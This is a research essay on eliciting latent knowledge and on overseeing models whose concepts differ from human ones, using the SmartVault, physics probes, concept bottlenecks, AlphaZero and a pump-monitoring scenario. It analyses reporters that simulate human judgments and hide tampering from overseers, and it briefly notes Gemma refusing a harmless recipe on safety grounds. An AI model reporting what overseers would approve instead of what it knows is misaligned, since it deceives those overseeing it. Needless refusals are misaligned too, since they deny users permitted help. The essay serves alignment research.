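### Translating or predicting the human answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) limit themselves to plain factual questions, which avoid most disputes about values. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor receives video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show. The system carries out the sequence whose forecast people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and they might leave the pedestal empty while the camera still shows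 a diamond.

To guard against this, the designers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's latent representation. They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently. At least two kinds of reporter would answer these cases perfectly. A direct translator computes the answer from the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator can check which points contain the diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person would conclude from them.

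| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view of the camera | No | No |
| Diamond gone, undetectable photograph on lens | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

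Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator and look for a case in which each would fail. A human operator could tamper with the vault deliberately and label the result truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that draws the best possible conclusions within human concepts, which would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training a network may produce knowledge faster than science can explain it. People could even adopt the most predictive model available, but it might have no variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call the remaining problem of finding how such a model corresponds to a human one "ontology identification".

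They also consider penalties on the reporter. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size depends only on that model. The translator may have to grow as the predictor becomes more detailed, so a penalty on complexity could favour the simulator. A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But translation could still be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, and the simulator may not need to solve any hard problems on the training cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine a case that defeats it, so these examples show how a method could fail, but not how often it would.

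### Three premises

Optimism about a particular concept is justified only if the model encodes the relevant fact, a simple map leads from the model's variables to the human concept, and the available data are enough to select that map. The physics experiments test each of these conditions to some extent.

| Case | The model encodes the fact | A simple map exists | Data can select the map |
|---|---|---|---|
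| Directions of Earth and Mars from the Sun | Supports | Supports: a linear formula is enough | Supports, with the true angles as labels |
| Single pendulum | Supports | Supports: a short nonlinear formula in the best runs | Supports, with true labels |
| Double pendulum | Weakens: velocities were imprecise | Weakens: nobody could name two variables | Not tested for those two |
| Othello board | Supports | Supports, once the labels are "mine" and "yours" | Mixed: probes succeeded, fine-tuning on few examples did not |
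| Planetary orbits | Supports, except for the planets' masses | Supports: linear for the ellipse or the force | Mixed: a linear probe did far better than fine-tuning |
| Lava lamp and flames | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Christiano and colleagues give a reason to expect the predictor in the vault to encode the tampering. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, it must have computed that the tampering would happen. But this argument applies only to facts that affect the forecast. Once a photograph covers the lens, the camera shows the same picture whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it. A predictor with a tight bottleneck could save space by not encoding which of these happened.

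Several of the networks seem to have left out facts in this way, such as precise velocities in the double pendulum and the masses of the simulated planets. One commenter in an online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem notes that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Longer forecasts would help in some cases. For example, if the photograph might fall off next week, the predictor has to model what is behind it.

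The premise about simple maps has the best support in physics, because linear formulas recovered planetary angles, many forces and the Othello board. How simple the map is depends on the human concept as well as the model. For example, the orbit model with a long history was easier to read in Kepler's terms than in Newton's.

Two recent papers make this premise more precise. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats a translation between ontologies as a linear map between their features, and shows that one model of a person's beliefs can replace another when a suitable map exists. *DSReg* addresses models that hold the full state but mix every physical factor into every variable. A linear probe can undo this mixing given labels, but the mixing still causes trouble for a monitor that watches one variable at a time. The paper offers a training method that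 recovers the individual factors up to their order and sign.

Neither result shows that the map stays simple as models improve. The larger version of the protein model ESM-2 matched more known concepts than the smaller one, which is mildly encouraging. The scrambled pendulum variables are less encouraging, because a linear probe would fail to recover the angle from them even though a short formula can.

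### Whether data can select the map

The orbit experiments show that labels alone may not be enough to select a good map. A linear probe on the unchanged model predicted the force far better than the fine-tuned model did. The restriction to linear formulas therefore seems to have contributed much to selecting the map.

The same restriction might not help in the vault. A model that has learned a lot about people may represent both what a person would believe and what is true, and a linear probe could find either one. If the two agree in every training case, the labels can't distinguish them.

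Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal results about this problem. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. They consider systems that get the best possible score from an evaluator under every change in circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every such system gives the answers the evaluator would approve, including the wrong ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

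The second result applies only to training methods that don't favour any system over others that do equally well in training. In practice, training usually favours some solutions over others, so the theorem doesn't determine which reporter real training would produce. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system use the same variables, so the problem arises even without a difference in concepts. When concepts do differ, they point out, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

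Other recent results are more encouraging about what data can do. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations. In the vault, though, separating the two reporters would require examples of undetectable tampering, which people can't label. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how well each answer was overseen, so that at deployment it can answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The model would have a range of evaluators to extrapolate from, but it might become the same reporter that defeated the truthful operator, one that simulates a very perceptive human instead of reporting what it knows.

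A toy experiment could test this. Researchers could train a network on video and sound from a ticking pendulum, sometimes replacing the live video with an old recording. People who saw only the video would label the arm's position, and the training labels would come only from live videos. On replayed videos, a direct translator would report the position indicated by the sound, while a human simulator would report the position shown in the video. The researchers would know the true position throughout.

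Physics experiments can usually supply a true state to compare a probe with. Researchers could tell that a probe was off by 10 degrees because they knew the real angle. The question about the diamond also has a true answer, although the overseers may be unable to check it. Many questions about human values have no agreed answer. If a probe for "what people would want" didn't match what people said, the probe might be wrong, or the people might be mistaken about what they want.

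### Will capable systems have simple maps?

Wentworth expects that most human concepts can be expressed in a capable AI system's terms without a very long translation. His argument starts from physical systems rather than minds. In *The Plan* (2025), he points out that collisions between gas molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, only the energy, the number of molecules and the container's volume are still useful for prediction, even for a superintelligent observer.

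This supports the premise that a good model encodes such quantities, but it reveals much less about how the model encodes them. Wentworth's open problems include which representations of this information are natural and how a trained network stores the structure of its environment. Natural latents also require the two agents to agree on some observable variables first. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that condensation, a related theory of how concepts form, has the same requirement. Both theories therefore need part of the translation to be in place already.

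Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, expects AI systems' thoughts to be extremely alien. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system, so overseers could not instruct the system reliably or interpret it well. Wentworth concludes that disaster is almost certain if concepts fail to converge.

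A sceptical reply makes a narrower prediction. It would not be surprising to find a recognisable concept of electrons in an AI system, but concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings should differ more from human ones. For example, a system that doesn't experience effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". According to the reply, human values are largely of this kind. The reply also expresses doubt that current training could reliably aim a system at a chosen concept, even if a short translation existed.

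*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that people and machines will keep sharing everyday concepts such as "dog" and "table", while machines' concepts in theoretical physics and other specialised fields will become alien to us. If so, physics would be one of the worst places to look for shared concepts in very capable AI, whereas according to the sceptical reply it is one of the best. The physics results so far come from small systems that people already understand, so they don't show which view is right.

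Another reply is that a system has to represent human values to predict human behaviour well, even if it doesn't share them. This is plausible, but what people do and say may be easier to predict from what they believe about themselves than from what is true of them. Researchers could investigate this with the concept "easy to understand", because people sometimes rate an explanation as easy and then fail a test on it. They could train a probe on a language model's activations using only explanations where the ratings and test results agreed, then see whether it predicted the ratings or the test results where the two disagreed.

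## Supervising a model whose concepts differ from ours

Suppose a company runs 300 pumps and trains a model on their vibration, temperature, pressure and motor current. The model predicts which pumps will fail within a week, and it misses far fewer failures than the engineers. Using a sparse autoencoder, the engineers find that most of this advantage depends on one feature. They study hundreds of recordings that activate the feature strongly but can't work out what the recordings have in common. The feature's activation doesn't track temperature, overall vibration or the age of the pump.

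The feature might track a kind of damage that nobody has described, or it might track which contractor last serviced the pump. In the second case, it would predict failures only until the company changed contractors. When the feature is high for a pump that looks healthy, the engineers have to decide whether to shut the pump down. The main approaches to supervising such a model differ in how closely its variables have to match human concepts.

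### Watching for known concepts

A supervisor can train a probe for each concept that matters and watch the readings while the model runs. For the pumps, the concepts might include bearing wear, misalignment and cavitation (vapour bubbles that form and collapse in the liquid). This approach needs a match in the third of the five senses, where each quantity can be read from its own direction. The readings can explain the model's decisions only if the model also uses those quantities.

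Probes can often find human concepts in a model's activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a less reassuring result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. In a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may instead drop the human concepts because earlier layers have already used them. In either case, a supervisor who probed only the early layers would get an incomplete picture of how the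 model chooses its moves.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. To test the last condition on the pump model, engineers could copy the activity that indicates a worn bearing into the activations for a healthy pump. The model should then tend to treat the healthy pump as worn.

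A probe alone tests only the first condition. In the neutrino study, for example, the network that estimated direction hardly used the features researchers could name. A model may also track a coarser version of a concept, as the Othello models partly did when they grouped boards by their legal moves. The pump model might not distinguish a worn bearing from a loose coupling if both lead to failure on the same schedule, even though they need different repairs.

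None of the probes would respond to the unnamed feature, so a pump could trigger a warning while every probe reading looked normal. Engineers could estimate how much the probes miss by trying to predict the model's warnings from the probe readings alone. The warnings they failed to predict would depend on something the probes don't measure.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes the named concepts part of the calculation. In the version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied, one network g turns the input x into a prediction for each concept on a list, and a second network f sees only those predictions:

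ŷ = f(g(x))

This is meant to guarantee the third and fourth senses of a match. Each concept has its own unit, and the answer depends only on these units. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur unit, and the diagnosis changes accordingly.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The other was identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a four-level scale.

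| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on g's finished predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. It also matched the human concepts better than linear probes did. Probes on the standard bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the bottlenecks got at most 3.4% wrong.

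Both tasks suited the method unusually well because experts had already found concepts that were nearly sufficient for the answer. Radiologists use the ten clinical concepts directly when they assign the grade. For the birds, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the labels left out differences between individual birds. The loss of accuracy could be much larger on a task where the best predictor is something people haven't named.

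The guarantee can also fail through what researchers call leakage. A concept unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose the pump model gives two pumps with unworn bearings scores of 0.10 and 0.20 for bearing wear. Both scores correctly count as "not worn", so the concept accuracy is perfect. But the second network can use the 0.20 as a signal that the unnamed feature is high. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young".

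*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information. In words, the model's version reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary testing won't detect it. One check is to keep only the concepts that should be irrelevant and see whether the model can still predict the answer. If it could predict pump failures from its unit for the colour of the housing, for example, that unit would have to contain something besides colour. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a more general measure based on information theory, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

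A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so task information didn't need to leak through them.

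Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 closes most of the gap. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this remedy and points out that the chosen list of concepts limits how far such a model can be both accurate and interpretable. If the list is incomplete, the model has to leak information, use a bypass or make worse predictions. The company could use this to measure how much the unnamed feature helps prediction. If a rounded bottleneck caught 70 of every 100 failures and the original model caught 90, at the same rate of false alarms, the named concepts would fall short by 20.

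### Favouring legible concepts during training

A milder approach is to choose training constraints that make human concepts more likely to emerge, without forcing every decision through a fixed list of concepts. Earlier examples include requiring messages to add up like forces and limiting laws of motion to a few terms. These constraints are mostly meant to produce separate, readable quantities, so supervisors still have to check whether the model uses those quantities.

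Koh and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the cost. When they trained both parts of the bottleneck together, they minimised

task error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at zero this is the standard network, which misidentified 17.5% of the birds. At the value they chose, 0.01, the error was 19.9%. As λ becomes very large, the method approaches the version that learns the concepts first, with an error of 24.3%. Concepts can also help a model learn. When the standard network predicted the attributes as a side task, its error fell to 16.2%, and the X-ray bottlenecks could match the standard network with many fewer training examples. But changing a concept in a side task doesn't change the model's answer, so a supervisor gains a readable quantity without any control over the decision.

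In the orbit experiments, restricting a transformer to two past positions made its variables more Newtonian but its predictions less accurate. Making a model legible probably reduces accuracy only slightly when human concepts already contain nearly everything the task needs, and more when they don't, which is unfortunately when supervisors most need help.

For the pumps, engineers might constrain the model so that wear never decreases and the risk of failure is the sum of contributions from separate parts. If the unnamed feature tracks slow corrosion, it could reappear as the wear of one part. If it tracks pressure pulses from a neighbouring pump on the same pipe, these constraints would exclude it. The engineers could train models with and without the constraints and examine the failures that only the unconstrained model predicted. If most of those failures were in pumps that shared a pipe,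 the engineers would have good reason to look for a cause there.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

People can also learn the concepts they lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four chess grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles.

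They represented a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero considers a move, it searches through many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and an inferior one, and looked for the sparsest direction that was always at least as active along the preferred line:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

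Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The researchers used positions where an earlier and a later version of AlphaZero disagreed, because these were more likely to involve advanced ideas.

The researchers eliminated 97.6% of the resulting directions because they were not useful for teaching. They tested each one on a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the later version's move in positions involving the concept. For the concepts they kept, training on examples of the concept helped the student much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games could, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

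Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
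| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Chess players know both ideas, but the grandmasters found AlphaZero's way of combining such ideas unfamiliar.

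The evidence that they learned these particular concepts is suggestive but weak. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation.

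The study also describes no comparison group of grandmasters who tried the second set of puzzles without being taught. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, although they think the second is less likely with such experienced players. A better test would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as the researchers did with the AI student. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes cases in which a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

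The scoring also poses a problem for supervision. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who noticed a mistake by AlphaZero would have lost a point. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But engineers who learned to recognise the unnamed pump feature might also learn to repeat the model's errors. They should therefore be tested on predicting real failures, including ones the model missed, rather than on predicting its warnings.

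### New words and explanatory optimism

When people begin to recognise a new concept, they need a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues, who warned against the label "sentiment neuron", recommend inventing one. The engineers might stop investigating the feature if they called it "early bearing wear", but with an invented name like "grell" they could still note that it rises in winter or falls after an oil change without committing to a cause. Doctors have similarly named many syndromes before anyone could explain them.

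Hewitt and colleagues also tried giving a language model, Gemma, a word for its own concept. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question. They then added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until asking for an answer with this quality made high-scoring answers more likely. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to answers that were "extremely" the new word and 3.2 to answers that were "extremely not" it. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits their observation that it often gave refusals its lowest scores. The difference in scores is modest, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

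A word can be useful even if no one fully understands it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method in which researchers train a new word to stand for an unwanted trait. They then use the word as the model's standing instruction while training on data that contain the trait, and remove that instruction before release. This is meant to make the model associate the trait with the word, so that the trait is less likely to appear without it. The method helps people control a trait they have already noticed, but it wouldn't tell the engineers what grell is.

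Whether people can learn enough of a model's concepts depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on alien concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as concepts that affect a model's behaviour but can't be put into human terms. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and leave the class of systems to be defined later.

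The AlphaZero study gives the weak form a little support, but only for concepts that had passed a strict test of teachability. Even if the principle is true, it may not help a supervisor in practice. Engineers who could understand grell after five years of study would still have to decide today whether to stop the pump. Explaining "most" of the behaviour may also not be enough, because an explanation that covered 99% of the model's warnings could still leave out the one type of failure that injures people.

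### Asking for a description in words

Researchers can also train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training examples need activations whose content is already known, such as those produced while a model reads about a particular subject. The describing model will therefore tend to match an activation that fits no human concept to the nearest familiar one. If its training rewards only answers that people accept, it could become the reporter that predicts human answers instead of translating what the other model has encoded.

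In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that a model could sometimes describe a learned internal representation without being trained to do so. They taught a small version of Gemma 3 seven new words, each from examples of one kind of answer, such as flattery or single-sentence answers. They changed only the numbers that represented each word. When they asked the model what the word learned from incorrect answers meant, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

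To check the descriptions, they replaced the new word in a request with its description and measured how much Gemma's answers changed. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. A second model, Gemini, wrote each full description by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

| Kind of answer | New word | Full description | Best one-word synonym |
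|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did well on average, but a description can pass this test without being a good explanation. The description for incorrect answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to make spelling mistakes. Such replies are certainly wrong, so they scored higher than the training examples. But a person reading this description would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent answer with a false fact as an example of the same concept.

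Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also found words that work for models but mean something different to people, which they call machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Two models could therefore agree on a description and act on it correctly without a person being able to learn anything from it.

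The test therefore needs people in it. For the pumps, suppose a language model describes grell as "irregular vibration just after start-up". Engineers who have seen only this description could rate new recordings for it. If their ratings don't follow the feature, the description has failed, however reasonable it sounds. If they do, the engineers can divide the feature into two parts:

grell = part predicted by the engineers' ratings + remainder

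The engineers can then check which part predicts failures. The description might account for 60% of the variation in grell while the remaining 40% provided all of the model's advantage over the engineers. The description would then be accurate but miss what makes the feature valuable. When no human concept fits, this test should find a large and useful remainder. The engineers wouldn't learn from it what the remainder is, but they would know not to accept the nearest familiar label.

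### Judging the outcomes

The company could instead ignore the model's concepts and judge it by its results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to trusting an oracle because of its track record rather than any explanation. The company would need a reliable way to measure what happens, but the model's concepts wouldn't have to match ours.

Once the engineers replace a pump, they can't find out whether the warning was right. To test the warnings, they could randomly choose half of the pumps that had one, keep those running where it was safe, and replace the others. If 40 of 50 pumps left running failed within a week, when 2 would normally fail, the warnings would be worth acting on even if the engineers didn't know what grell was.

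A track record is less useful for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure follows fewer than one in 10,000 all-clear predictions, the company would need about 30,000 of them with no such failure. With 300 pumps and one prediction per pump each week, that would take about two years. The result would also apply only to similar conditions. If grell tracks the contractor, for example, the model could predict well until the contract ended and then start to fail.

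Some outcomes are also hard to judge without the model's own concepts. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but people could see that it won the game without understanding the move. Suppose instead that the company lets the pump model set the speed of every pump as well as issue warnings. The model proposes a schedule that will cause a few more failures this year but keep grell low throughout the plant. The benefit might appear in ten years, or only if there is a flood. The engineers can count this year's failures, but they have no way to measure whether the plant is in better condition.

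The engineers could ask the model to translate the benefit into failures avoided per decade, but that would be another of its forecasts. It would be safer to ask for predictions they can check along the way, such as how the vibration of particular pumps will change within six months, and to try the schedule on part of the plant first. This would test the model's claims about vibration, but not any benefit that has no effect on anything they know how to measure.
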